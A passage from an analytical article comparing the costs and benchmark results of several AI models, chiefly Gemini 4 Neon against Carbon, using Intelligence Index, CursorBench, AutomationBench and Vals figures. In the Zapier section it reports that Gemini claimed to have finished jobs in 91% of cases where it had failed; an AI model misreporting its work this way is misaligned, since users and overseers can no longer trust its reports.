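Neon has less room to use extra tokens before it costs as much as Carbon when output makes up most of the bill. Aleinikov calculates that a ten-turn coding session, with 80,000 cached tokens, 4,000 fresh input tokens and 6,000 output tokens per turn, costs $1.14 on Neon and $1.52 on standard Carbon. Output accounts for 79% of Neon's bill, and the 38-cent difference would pay for only 42% more output.

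Aleinikov counts the 80,000 tokens as already cached on the first turn, so the totals are slightly low for a session that starts with nothing cached. Sending the tokens once at the full rate would add about 23 cents on Neon and 30 cents on Carbon, and Neon would still be 25% cheaper.

Trying a cheaper model first saves money only if it succeeds often enough. Suppose a team runs each job on Neon and repeats it on Carbon if Neon fails. With the token counts of the repair job, the expected cost is $1.62 plus $2.16 multiplied by Neon's failure rate. This is less than the $2.16 cost of going straight to Carbon only if Neon succeeds more than 75% of the time. Starting with Hydrogen and falling back on Neon saves money if Hydrogen succeeds more than 50% of the time, because Hydrogen costs half as much as Neon. Both thresholds assume that the models use equal numbers of tokens and that the team can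 spot a failure at no cost. If an engineer has to spend ten minutes checking each result, that time will usually cost more than the tokens.

Aleinikov recommends a similar arrangement, in which software sends easy requests to Hydrogen, harder ones to Neon and the hardest to Carbon or Opus 5.5. It works best when the software picks a model at the start of a job. One model can't use a cache built for another, so an agent that switches from Neon to Carbon halfway through has to resend its whole history at the full input rate. A history of 180,000 tokens would cost 72 cents in the first request to Carbon, instead of under 4 cents.

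### Why the price per token can't settle the cost per task

Carbon and Argon had identical token prices in November, although Google said that Carbon uses more tokens than Argon. The token prices of Neon and Carbon likewise don't show how the two models differ in token use.

At standard prices, Neon's saving over Carbon is 1 − 0.75*r*, where *r* is the number of tokens Neon uses divided by the number Carbon uses. Neon would be 62.5% cheaper if it used half as many tokens as Carbon, and 50% more expensive if it used twice as many. The 17% saving that Artificial Analysis measured at xhigh corresponds to an *r* of about 1.11, and the larger savings Google claims require an *r* below 1.

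Neon's 25% lower token price is not enough reason to reject Google's 60% figure or to promise a customer 25% off.

*r* is hard to guess because thinking can change the bill so much. In another of Faisal's examples, a team runs 10,000 agent turns a month on Carbon with a large cached prompt and pays about $2,280 at the standard price. If longer reasoning doubles the output, the bill rises 70%, to about $3,880. On Neon, the two bills would be $1,710 and $2,910. A team that moved from Carbon to Neon and doubled its output would therefore pay $630 a month more than before, despite the cheaper tokens.

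### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol

Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Faisal. Carbon's standard rates are the same, so Neon is 25% cheaper than Opus 5.5 for both input and output. Carbon's introductory price, which has ended, was half that of Opus 5.5.

Cached input prices seem to follow the same pattern. Aleinikov says the ten-turn session costs $1.52 on Opus 5.5, the same as on standard Carbon. That total is correct only if Opus 5.5 also has a cached rate of $0.20.

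The 25% figure is less exact between companies than between Neon and Carbon. Companies split text into tokens differently, so the same document can produce more tokens with one than with another. If Anthropic's method produced 10% more tokens from a contract than Google's, reading it with Opus 5.5 would cost as much as reading it with a Google model priced at $4.40 per million tokens. The difference could equally go the other way, and it would affect the bill even before counting any tokens used for thinking.

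Park describes GPT-6.2 Sol's price as similar to Neon's, which is too vague to show which model's tokens are cheaper. OpenAI may also set different ratios between the prices of fresh input, cached input and output. If so, the percentage difference in cost between the two models would vary by job, and a developer would have to put all three of Sol's rates into the formula. Sol could be cheaper than Neon for an agent that rereads a large project and more expensive for one that writes long reports, or the reverse.

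## Artificial Analysis's measurements of ability, cost and speed

Neon's cost per task depends on how many tokens it uses as well as on its list prices. Artificial Analysis counted those tokens for the launch by running Neon through its Intelligence Index. At its xhigh level, Neon scored 61 to Carbon's 60 and cost 17% less per task. At high, its default level, it matched Carbon for less than half the cost. Both comparisons use Carbon at high, its top level, and at its standard price. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, however, and probably costs less per task than Neon at xhigh.

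### How the Intelligence Index works

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index on 27 October, three weeks before Neon. The index is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories. The table uses Artificial Analysis's weights and task counts for the current version, 5.0.1. The last column shows each test's weight divided by its number of tasks, which is the number of index points a model gains by reliably solving one more task.

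| Category | Test | Work tested | Tasks × attempts | Weight | Points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 91 × 1 | 15% | n/a |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Jobs across several business apps | 657 × 1 | 5% | 0.01 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional PDFs | 100 × 5 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 × 3 | 15% | 0.11 |
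| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs in a terminal | 66 × 3 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research work in a terminal | 70 × 3 | 15% | 0.21 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 × 5 | 10% | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 × 1 | 15% | under 0.01 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 1,000 × 1 | 10% | 0.01 |

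AA-Briefcase gives models an Elo rating, as used in chess, rather than a simple pass rate. The rating is based mainly on comparisons between two models' work on the same task. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index.

For the coding and science tests, Artificial Analysis uses the same harness for every model, either mini-SWE-agent or its own program, Stirrup. Neon therefore gets no help from Antigravity, and Opus 5.5 gets none from Claude Code. About 60% of the index relies on private questions or withheld answers, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on the test, deliberately or by accident.

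The tests are deliberately hard. The index leaves out 30 of CritPt v2's 70 physics problems, which seven leading models solved on all five attempts. The difficulty helps distinguish the best models from one another, but makes the index a poor guide to easy work, on which Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen might all succeed.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced its cost and time figures in June, it divided the total for the whole index by the number of tasks. It explains on its model pages that its charts now show weighted averages. More than three quarters of the 5,156 tasks are short questions from AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, so a plain average would mostly reflect the cost of answering those.

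### Whether one point is a real difference

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with a reported score of 65. GPT-6.2 Astra follows with 62, Neon at xhigh with 61, Carbon with 60, Opus 5.5 with 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 57. Neon at high reportedly scores 59.6. Most of these scores are rounded, so Neon at xhigh could lead Carbon by anything from almost nothing to almost two points.

Very few tasks separate the two models. A model would gain a full point by reliably solving five more of the 70 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks or four more of the 40 CritPt problems.

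A rough margin of error follows from the task counts. If a model passes a share *p* of a test's *n* tasks, and the test has weight *w*, the standard error of the whole index is about

√(sum of *w*² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* over all the tests)

Terminal-Bench-Science has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points at a 65% pass rate, which contributes 0.86 points to the index at the test's 15% weight. The eight tests other than AA-Briefcase have a combined standard error of about 1.5 points.

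If two models' results on the same tasks had a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be about 1.2 points, which is larger than Neon's one-point lead.

A change in grading can also move scores by a point. In October, Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Carbon 59, two points above OpenAI's earlier model GPT-6 Astra. By mid-November GPT-6 Astra still had 57, but Carbon had risen to 60, probably because Artificial Analysis regraded every model's physics answers that month.

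Most of Neon's lead over Carbon seems to come from AA-Briefcase, where Neon's rating is 1700 and Carbon's was 1609 in October. That difference is worth about 0.7 index points. This is some evidence that Neon does better office work at xhigh, but the two models are best treated as tied on the index as a whole. Fable 5.2's four-point lead over Neon is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Neon at xhigh against Carbon at high

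| | Neon, xhigh | Carbon, high |
|---|---|---|
| Index score | 61 | 60 |
| Cost per task, standard prices | $6.44 | $7.76 |
| Time per task | about 21 minutes | about 36 minutes |
| Writing speed | about 110 tokens a second | about 57 tokens a second |
| Output per task | about 141,000 tokens | 123,000 tokens |

Artificial Analysis reports that Neon used about 15% more output tokens than Carbon. Neon's token count in the table is calculated by adding 15% to the 123,000 tokens that Artificial Analysis had counted for Carbon in October.

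The 17% saving comes entirely from Neon's lower token prices. At Carbon's standard prices, Neon's tokens would have cost $8.59 per task, 11% more than Carbon's did.

Input accounts for about two-thirds of each bill. At $20 per million tokens, Carbon's 123,000 output tokens cost $2.46, which leaves $5.30 for input. The same calculation for Neon gives $2.12 for output and $4.32 for input. Neon's input prices are 25% lower, so it must also have used about 9% more input, with cached tokens weighted by their discounted price. This is probably because an agent rereads its earlier steps at every request, so longer output also means more input.

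At Carbon's introductory price, available until the end of November, the same task would have cost about $3.88. A customer who switched from Carbon to Neon at xhigh on launch day would have paid 66% more per task for a score that was at best slightly higher.

Neon wrote 1.9 times as fast but finished only 1.7 times as fast, because it wrote more text.

Artificial Analysis calculates the time per task from a model's writing speed rather than timing the task directly. It counts only the time the model spends generating tokens, leaving out the wait for the first token and other overhead. The figures are consistent with this method, since 123,000 tokens at 57 a second take 36 minutes and 141,000 at 110 a second take 21 minutes. A person waiting for an agent would also have to wait for software tests to run and web pages to load.

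### Both models at high

Artificial Analysis found that, at the high setting, Neon matched Carbon for less than half of Carbon's cost at standard prices, or under $3.88 per task. Neon's reported score of 59.6 is consistent with a match because Carbon's score of 60 is rounded and could be anything from 59.5 to just under 60.5.

Neon at high would have been slightly cheaper per task than Carbon even during Carbon's introductory offer in November, when a Carbon task cost $3.88 at the discounted price. This was true even though each Neon token cost 50% more than a Carbon token.

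The result also limits how many tokens Neon can have used. Its tokens cost 75% as much as Carbon's at the standard price, so to halve the bill it must have used fewer than two thirds as many (0.50 ÷ 0.75). If output fell in the same proportion as input, Neon generated fewer than 82,000 tokens per task. At 110 tokens a second, generating 82,000 would take about 12 and a half minutes. This is an estimate, because input could have fallen proportionally more than output, or the reverse.

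### Why the published savings range from 17% to more than half

The last column of this table shows how many tokens Neon would have to use for every 100 Carbon uses, calculated at Carbon's standard price and assuming the same mix of input and output. For Google's two claims, the standard price is also an assumption.

| Saving | Source | Neon's level | Carbon's level | Carbon's price | Tasks | Neon's tokens per 100 of Carbon's |
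|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Artificial Analysis | xhigh | high | standard | Intelligence Index | 111 |
| 32% | Google | high | not stated | not stated | not stated | 91 |
| about 40% | Google | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | 80 |
| over 50% | Artificial Analysis | high | high | standard | Intelligence Index | under 67 |

The two results from Artificial Analysis use the same tasks and the same thinking level and price for Carbon. They differ only in Neon's thinking level, which changes the saving from 17% to more than 50%, so the published figures don't contradict each other.

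Google's 32% is harder to place. It may be a comparison at the default levels, which would put Carbon at medium.

That explanation is consistent with costs on the Intelligence Index. If Neon at high costs at most $3.88 per task, and that is 32% less than Carbon at medium, then Carbon at medium costs at most $5.71, which is at least 26% less than Carbon at high. Such a difference is easy to believe, since Artificial Analysis found that another model, Opus 5.5, cost $0.98 per task at its lowest thinking level and $10.04 at its highest. But Google may equally have used different tasks. Measuring Carbon at medium on the index would help to decide between the two explanations.

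The 40% figure could come from another set of tasks or be a rounded version of a similar result. It is the least documented figure, so there is little reason to use it in a budget when the others are available.

How much a customer saves depends on the switch they plan to make. Someone moving from Carbon at high to Neon at high can expect to save closer to 50% on tasks like those in the index, while someone who wants Neon's highest score can expect to save about 17%. Google's 32% may be the best guide for a developer who leaves both models at their defaults, if that is what Google compared.

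### Testing the "three times faster" claim

At xhigh the claim fails on these tasks, because Neon was only 1.7 times as fast. At high it could be true, depending on how much Neon writes:

speed-up = (Neon's writing speed ÷ Carbon's) × (Carbon's output tokens ÷ Neon's)

The first ratio is 110 ÷ 57, or 1.93. For a speed-up of 3, the second ratio has to be 1.55, so Neon must generate about 36% fewer tokens than Carbon, or about 79,000 instead of 123,000 on the index tasks. This is a calculation from the published speeds, not a measurement by Artificial Analysis.

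The cost result at the high setting suggests that Neon used at least a third fewer tokens overall. That is close to the 36% reduction required for a threefold speed-up, so a speed-up of about that size is plausible when both models run at high.

The answer depends heavily on the writing speeds. Aleinikov gives Neon's speed as 127 tokens a second. O'Shei reported the same figure from OpenRouter, along with 46 tokens a second for Carbon. At those speeds, Neon would have to write only 8% fewer tokens to be three times as fast. Speeds on a hosted service change with the number of customers and the hardware, so both pairs of readings could have been accurate when they were taken.

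Google's speed and cost claims can also both be true of the same tasks. If Neon wrote 36% fewer tokens than Carbon but used only 13% less input, it would be three times as fast at 60% of the standard price, assuming Carbon's mix of costs on the index. Nothing shows that Google's tasks looked like this, but the two figures don't require unusual token use.

Time spent on tools makes the claim harder to meet. If a job takes Carbon 36 minutes of writing and 10 minutes of software tests, Neon would have to finish in just over 15 minutes to take a third of the time. The tests would still take 10 of those minutes, leaving Neon time to write about 35,000 tokens, 71% fewer than Carbon. Google's promise of fast end-to-end completion is therefore most believable for jobs where the model's own writing takes up nearly all the time, such as drafting a report from files it already has.

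*Gemini 4 Neon Targets Carbon-Level Reasoning at Lower Cost* (Voss, 2026) reports that Neon takes about 56.5 seconds to produce its first token at xhigh, which makes that level unsuitable for live chat or customer support.

### What xhigh adds

Moving Neon from high to xhigh costs at least $2.56 more per task and adds about 1.4 index points, or $1.83 a point. Artificial Analysis found that going from Opus 5.5's lowest level to its highest added 23 points for $9.06, or 39 cents a point. The comparison isn't exact, because it sets Neon's last step against Opus 5.5's full range and the last step usually adds the least, but Neon still gains little from xhigh.

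If 1.4 index points meant 1.4 more successes per hundred tasks, each extra success would cost at least about $180. This is only a rough guide, because the index isn't a pure success rate. It suggests that xhigh makes sense when a failure is expensive, such as a missed bug that would stop a company's sales for an hour, and that high is better for most repeated work.

Artificial Analysis found that Neon scored lower on GDP.pdf with more thinking. Neon scored 33.4% at high, in line with the best on record for this test, but 28.0% at xhigh, slightly below Carbon's 28.4% at high.

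In GDP.pdf, the model reads long professional documents, 4,592 pages in all, and answers in one turn without tools. An AI judge checks each answer against an average of about 13 criteria per task. The headline score counts only answers that meet every criterion, according to Artificial Analysis.

That rule turns small differences in how often models meet each criterion into large differences in how many answers pass. If a model met each criterion 91.8% of the time, independently of the others, about 33% of its answers would pass. At 90.5%, about 28% would. Neon's drop of 5.4 points could therefore come from missing just over one more criterion in a hundred.

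The drop is 27 of the 500 attempts, and with five attempts per task, as few as six tasks could account for it. It deserves attention but doesn't prove that xhigh is generally worse with documents. Longer reasoning might make Neon omit a required detail from its final answer or replace a correct reading with a wrong one. A company that processes contracts or invoices should test both levels on its own files before paying for xhigh.

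GDP.pdf counts for only 5% of the index, so the drop lowered Neon's score by less than 0.3 points. Gains on the other tests more than offset it.

### The Coding Agent Index

On its separate Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis scores each model together with the coding program a customer would use.

| Model and level | Harness | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon, xhigh | Antigravity CLI | 59 | $6.86 |
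| Claude Fable 5.2, xhigh | Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 |

Carbon scored 55 at high. Neon scored 58.6 before rounding, according to Voss, who describes it as leading the index. That puts its lead over each Claude model between 0.1 and 1.1 points, which is too small to show that it codes better. Rounding also explains why Artificial Analysis puts Neon three points ahead of Carbon although the printed scores differ by four.

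The cost difference is much more convincing. Neon cost 46% less per task than Opus 5.5 and 56% less than Fable 5.2, with nearly equal scores.

Some of that saving may come from the harness. On the Intelligence Index, where both models' coding and science agents run in the same software, Neon at xhigh cost 36% less than Opus 5.5, a saving ten percentage points smaller. The tasks also differ, so the gap can't all be attributed to Antigravity. But the choice of coding program can clearly affect cost. In October, Artificial Analysis reported that GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which divides work between Anthropic and OpenAI models, came within two points of Opus 5.5 in Claude Code at half the cost per task.

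Neon's coding score can't be reliably compared with scores from October. Carbon scored 59 and Opus 5.5 scored 62 then, but both scores had fallen by four points when Neon came out. Artificial Analysis probably changed the tests, since its October article refers to FrontierCode 1.1, an older version of the coding test now in the Intelligence Index. Comparing Neon's 59 with Carbon's October 59 would wrongly suggest that Neon was no better than Carbon at coding.

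### Office documents and visual files

AA-Briefcase gives an agent tasks from multi-week business projects, with thousands of source files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. The agent has no internet access and submits finished files. Artificial Analysis scores the files on whether they meet set requirements, on the quality of the analysis and on presentation.

Neon's overall rating at xhigh was 1700, 91 points above Carbon's October rating. On the usual Elo scale, that means a judge would prefer Neon's work about 63% of the time. The largest improvement was in presentation, where Artificial Analysis gave Neon 1771, 45 points above the previous leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Carbon's presentation rating in October was 1598, 173 points below Neon's, which means a judge would prefer Neon's presentation about 73% of the time.

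Neon ranks below Sonnet 5.5 overall on the test. Sonnet 5.5 had a rating of 1812 in October, so Neon seems to produce the best-looking documents but not the best work. Its formatting could still save a consultant an hour when turning figures into slides.

Three AI models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge the comparisons of analysis and presentation, with one model judging each comparison. Using models from three companies limits the effect of any bias a judge might have toward its own maker's style, but human clients might not share the judges' preferences. The 91 tasks also come from only four projects, so the result could change with a different set of businesses.

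The third test of knowledge work, Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA), tests agents on work with complex visual files. Google DeepMind designed it and launched it with Artificial Analysis on 10 November, eight days before Neon's release. Neon scored 56% on the measure Artificial Analysis reports, "Climb WSR", against 54% for Carbon and 57% for Fable 5.2.

Google could easily have developed Neon with this kind of task in mind, and a company is likely to test for abilities it has been working on. MKA may therefore be less reliable than an outside test as evidence that Neon has improved. The scores don't strongly favour Google, however, since an Anthropic model comes first. MKA isn't part of the Intelligence Index, so it didn't affect Neon's score of 61 there.

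### GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol

Neon compares least favorably with two models that OpenAI released just before it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published the day before Neon's launch, lists GPT-6.2 Astra's prices per million tokens as $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cached input. Each price is 2.67 times Neon's. Yet Park reports that Astra at its top level costs less per task than Neon at xhigh.

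For that to be true, Astra has to use fewer than three eighths as many tokens as Neon, assuming a similar mix. The earlier GPT-6 Astra shows that this is realistic. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a writing speed of 39 tokens a second and a time of 22.2 minutes per task, which works out to about 52,000 output tokens, compared with about 141,000 for Neon at xhigh. GPT-6 Astra wrote about a third as fast as Neon but took only about a minute longer per task because it wrote far fewer tokens.

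GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 per task. GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output prices are 20% lower and its cached input price is 60% lower, so it would cost less than $5 per task with the same token use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both new models also need fewer output tokens, which would reduce the cost further. Park's report is therefore very likely right. A customer running Neon at xhigh could probably get an equal or slightly better score from GPT-6.2 Astra for less money.

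GPT-6.2 Sol is a cheaper competitor to Neon. Its tokens cost $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than Neon's. Artificial Analysis gives it 57 on the index at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's cost per task, or roughly 94 cents. Neon at xhigh scores four points more but costs nearly seven times as much per task. At high, it scores 2.6 points more and costs up to four times as much.

Artificial Analysis also plots which models give the best score for their cost. A model is on this "Pareto frontier" if no other model scores at least as well for less money. On 17 November, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on the frontier, so Carbon was not on it. Neon at xhigh would not be on it either if Astra is both better and cheaper. Neon at high has a better chance, depending on how Astra does at its lower levels. GPT-6 Astra's cost ranged from $1.42 to $6.24 across its levels, so the new Astra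 probably also has a level that costs less than $3.88.

OpenAI's lead is less clear in coding. Astra did no better than its predecessor on the Coding Agent Index, and Sol lost three points, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. Even so, Artificial Analysis places several levels of both models on the cost frontier for coding.

Sol's low cost weakens the case for starting every task on Neon. A team could try each job on Sol for 94 cents and repeat it on Neon at high, for up to $3.88, only when Sol fails. If the team can spot failures cheaply and Sol succeeds on more than about a quarter of the jobs, this costs less than starting with Neon.

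## Tests on particular kinds of work and developers' own trials

The Intelligence Index averages nine kinds of test, so it is only a rough guide to any one job. Cursor, Zapier and Vals AI publish narrower tests, and a few developers have published their own trials of Neon. On most of these tests, Neon scores about as well as Carbon or slightly better, usually at a lower cost per task. The saving is 30% on the Vals Index and probably 62% on Cursor's coding test with both models set to high. But on short questions, Neon can cost more than models with higher token prices, and its xhigh setting adds little for its price.

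### Coding tasks from Cursor

Cursor sells a coding tool that runs models from several companies. Its test, CursorBench 4.1, consists of ambiguous, multi-file tasks from real sessions in that tool. According to the research group Epoch AI, the tasks include bug finding, editing, planning and code review. The table gives the correctness score and average cost per task.

| Thinking level | Neon | Carbon | Hydrogen |
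|---|---|---|---|
| low | 45.5%, $1.26 | 55.0%, $8.64 | 23.9%, $0.28 |
| medium | 57.7%, $3.07 | 60.4%, $7.22 | 46.4%, $1.28 |
| high | 63.7%, $6.54 | 61.5%, $8.52 | 57.3%, $4.57 |
| xhigh | 65.4%, $10.67 | no such level | 61.4%, $8.09 |

Neon holds the top two places on the leaderboard, at its xhigh and high settings. At the high setting, it cost exactly as much per task as Claude Opus 5.5 at xhigh and scored seven points more. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting scored 61.3% for $48.11. The newest OpenAI model on the leaderboard is GPT-5.6 Sol, so Neon can't be compared with GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol on this test.

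Turning down the thinking level lowers costs much more on Neon than on Carbon. Going from high to medium cut Neon's cost by 53% and Carbon's by only 15%. Carbon cost slightly more at low than at high because, although it wrote less than half as many tokens, it took 127 steps instead of 97 and so reread its history more often. Neon at medium scored 2.7 points higher than Carbon at low, for just over a third of the cost.

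The results also count against Google's advice to start with Hydrogen, at least for this kind of coding. Neon at medium scored about the same as Hydrogen at high and cost a third less. Neon's tokens cost twice as much, but it wrote 47,000 per task, compared with Hydrogen's 114,000. Neon at high also beat Hydrogen at xhigh for less money. The two models were about even only at lower settings, where Neon at low and Hydrogen at medium both scored about 46% for about $1.27.

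How much Neon saves over Carbon depends on whether Cursor used Carbon's introductory price or its standard price.

The token counts suggest that Carbon's bill was calculated at the introductory price. Excluding output costs, Neon's bill at high would cover about 31,000 fresh input tokens per step, and Hydrogen's about 32,000. Carbon's would cover 38,000 at the introductory price but only 16,000 at the standard price. Carbon took more steps than either of the others, so its history should have been longer, but the standard price would imply one about half as long.

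If that inference is right, Carbon's costs in the table double at the standard price. Neon then costs 62% less than Carbon with both models at high, 55% less with both at their default levels, and 37% less with Neon at xhigh and Carbon at high. If Cursor already used the standard price, the first two savings shrink to 23% and 9%, and Neon at xhigh costs 25% more than Carbon at high. The first set of figures is closer to what Artificial Analysis measured.

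### Office automation at Zapier

Zapier sells software that automates work across business apps. Each task in its test, AutomationBench, has its own small simulated company, with customer records, spreadsheets and an inbox. An agent receives one message and has to complete the task alone.

In one sample task, the agent receives a message asking it to mark a deal with "Meridian Corp" as won and notify the right team. The records contain three companies with similar names and two exchange rates from different dates, and the rule for whom to notify is in an old email. A program then checks the resulting data, rather than the agent's own report of what it did, against six conditions, including that the wrong teams received nothing. The agent passes only if it meets all six.

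Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* lists a top score of 56.32%, the result Google reported for Neon. The top run solved 370 of 657 private tasks at $1.69 per task, while the second-place run solved 357 at $0.88 per task. The top run therefore cost about $530 more in total, or about $41 for each of the 13 additional tasks it solved. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much it costs to have an employee fix a failed task.

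The leaderboard also compares models by business area, using each model's best thinking level. The percentages imply the task counts in this table.

| Area | Tasks | Neon's best | Carbon's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 117 | 59.0% (xhigh) | 56.4% (high) |
| Marketing | 100 | 68.0% (xhigh) | 64.0% (medium) |
| Operations | 100 | 68.0% (low) | 68.0% (high) |
| Customer support | 100 | 45% or less | 46.0% (medium) |
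| Finance | 120 | 65.0% (medium) | 60.0% (medium) |
| Human resources | 120 | 39.2% or less | 36.7% or less |

Carbon solved at most 360 tasks, or 54.8%, even when counting its best level in each area, so Neon leads it by at least 1.5 points overall. Zapier says results typically vary by less than 1% between runs, so the lead is probably real but small. The leads within single areas are less certain. In sales, Neon beat the older Argon by only one task, and choosing each model's best level gives Neon four chances to do well and Carbon only three.

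Most of Neon's advantage over Carbon is in finance, marketing and sales. On these results, a company that wants to automate customer support has no reason to prefer Neon apart from cost. In human resources, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 43.3%.

In Zapier's analysis of why agents fail, Gemini reported that it had finished the job in 91% of the cases where it had failed. The analysis, which included OpenAI's older GPT-5.4, predates Neon, whose rate may differ. But a team that plans to try a cheap model first and repeat failed jobs on a better one can't rely on an agent's own report to decide which jobs need repeating.

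### Finance, coding, law and tax at Vals AI

Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) combines eight tests into one score, weighting each sector by its share of the US economy. On 25 November, Neon ranked third with 69.2%, behind Fable 5.2 (70.1%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (69.4%) and ahead of fourth-placed Carbon (68.8%).

Google had reported a week earlier that Neon was in second place with 70.9%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol also lost more than a point each over that week, so Vals AI probably changed or regraded one of the tests, and Neon's lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

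| Test | Share of index | Neon | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis by an agent | 26.1% | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Building financial models in Excel | 26.1% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12.2% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| Building complete apps | 12.2% | 80.2% | 75.8% |
| Moving programs to another language | 12.2% | 75.8% | 80.1% |
| Legal research | 3.9% | 56.3% | 55.8% |
| Long legal assignments | 3.9% | 19.6% | 17.5% |
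| Corporate tax questions | 3.3% | 54.9% | 51.8% |

Neon is well ahead of Carbon at building apps but well behind at translating programs between programming languages, so a combined coding score hides a difference that might matter to customers. The translation gap is uncertain because the index uses only 60 tasks from that test.

The cost difference is larger. Neon averaged $7.40 per test and Carbon $10.51, a saving of 30%, close to the 32% Google claims. Vals AI probably used Carbon's standard price. If it had used Carbon's introductory price, Neon's tokens would have cost about a quarter more than Carbon's, even though Neon used 17% fewer. Neon took 31 minutes and Carbon 48, so Neon was 1.5 times as fast, while Google claims "three times".

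Hydrogen cost slightly more than Neon here too, at $7.75, and scored two points lower. It used 2.7 times as many tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, which probably costs less than Neon at xhigh on the Intelligence Index, cost $10.68 on this benchmark and scored 66.4%. GPT-6.2 Sol was again cheaper, at $3.18, and scored 65.1%.

Google also cites Neon's first places in tests of legal research and tax. In the legal test, an agent researches a question in US law and writes an answer with sources. In one sample question, a haulage company has leased two refrigerated trailers, the compressors have failed and the manufacturer is bankrupt. The agent has to work out whether the company can stop paying the finance firm that owns the trailers.

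In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), practising lawyers list the points a correct answer must contain, about nine on average, and an answer that misses any of them counts as wrong. An AI judge applies the lists. It agreed with the majority of three human experts 87.4% of the time, more often than individual experts did.

Neon solved 117 of the 208 questions in the private set (56.3%), one more than Carbon (55.8%). Muse Spark 1.3 Max solved 115 in early November at 59 cents a question, compared with $8.74 a question for Carbon. A law firm with similar questions has reason to try Muse Spark before paying for either of Google's models.

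Neon's lead on tax work is slightly firmer. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) has 193 questions, mostly on federal corporate tax, and tax professionals wrote the points each answer must include. Its main score gives partial credit, but the figures in the index match its stricter measure, which counts only answers that meet every requirement. By that measure, Neon answered 106 questions correctly, Hydrogen 101 and Carbon 100, whereas no model had reached half in September.

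Even "US law" may be too broad a category to predict how a model will do on a particular firm's questions. Carbon answered 70% of the health-law questions correctly, but only 45% on family law. On the long legal assignments from Harvey, a legal software company, Argon scored 27.1% and beat both newer models. A firm that mainly drafts documents can't infer much from Neon's first place in research.

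### SimpleBench and Agent Arena

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning with trick questions and spatial puzzles. *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* (Copes, 2026) cites the benchmark's public data, in which Neon came second with 94.4%. Fable 5.2 scored 94.9%, Carbon 92.6% and Opus 5.5 88.4%. The human baseline is 83.7%.

The reported costs and token counts imply a little over 200 questions per run. Neon therefore trails Fable 5.2 by about one question and leads Carbon by about four. All the Gemini 4 models score above 91%, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

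| Model | Score | Output tokens per question | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 94.9% | 537 | $5.15 |
| Neon | 94.4% | 2,385 | $7.99 |
| Carbon, introductory price | 92.6% | 7,456 | $16.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 575 | $2.74 |

Neon cost half as much as Carbon even at Carbon's introductory price. At the standard price, Carbon's run would cost $32.42, and Neon's would be 75% cheaper. But Neon cost 55% more than Fable 5.2, because Fable 5.2 needed far fewer output tokens. Fable 5.2's list price is $40 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for Neon.

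According to AiSeek's summary of Google's announcement, Neon ranks second on Agent Arena for "steerability", broadly how well an agent follows directions. The summary gives no score, cost or thinking level for that rank, and no result for Carbon, so a customer can't use it to choose between the two models.

### The testers' interests and early access

Cursor and Zapier have a reason to measure accurately because their products depend on other companies' models, and choosing a poor one would hurt their service. Zapier's *Introducing AutomationBench* says the company first built the test to decide which models to use in its products. Neither company has an obvious reason to favor Google over Anthropic or OpenAI, though both benefit from good relations with all three. A bigger limitation is that their test tasks resemble their customers' work.

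8VC, an investor in Vals AI, writes in *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* that the company has "no model to sell". 8VC profits if Vals AI does well, so its praise calls for some caution, but having no model to sell does remove one conflict of interest for Vals AI. Vals AI also offers a separate set of 200 legal questions for license. A model developer that licensed the set could practise on questions very similar to those in the test without seeing the test itself.

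Google quoted results from all three testers on launch day, so someone had run Neon on their tests before the public could use it. Because Zapier and Vals AI keep their test questions private, they almost certainly had early access and ran Neon themselves. Early access doesn't change how a program checks a customer record, but it could have let Google see weak results and keep improving Neon before release.

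The larger problem is that Google chose which outside results to announce. The testers' own pages partly correct for this, since Zapier's includes the business areas where Neon doesn't lead and Vals AI's includes the tests where Neon lost to Carbon. But they can't correct for tests that Google never mentioned.

Republished scores can also make the evidence look broader than it is. Epoch AI publishes a chart of CursorBench scores, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so the chart is not a second measurement.

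### Trials by individual developers

Flavio Copes, who writes about programming, ran Neon, Carbon and Opus 5.5 on two small coding tasks, a rewrite of a commit message (the note that describes a change to code) and a search through a 100,000-token prompt. Neon got every answer right.

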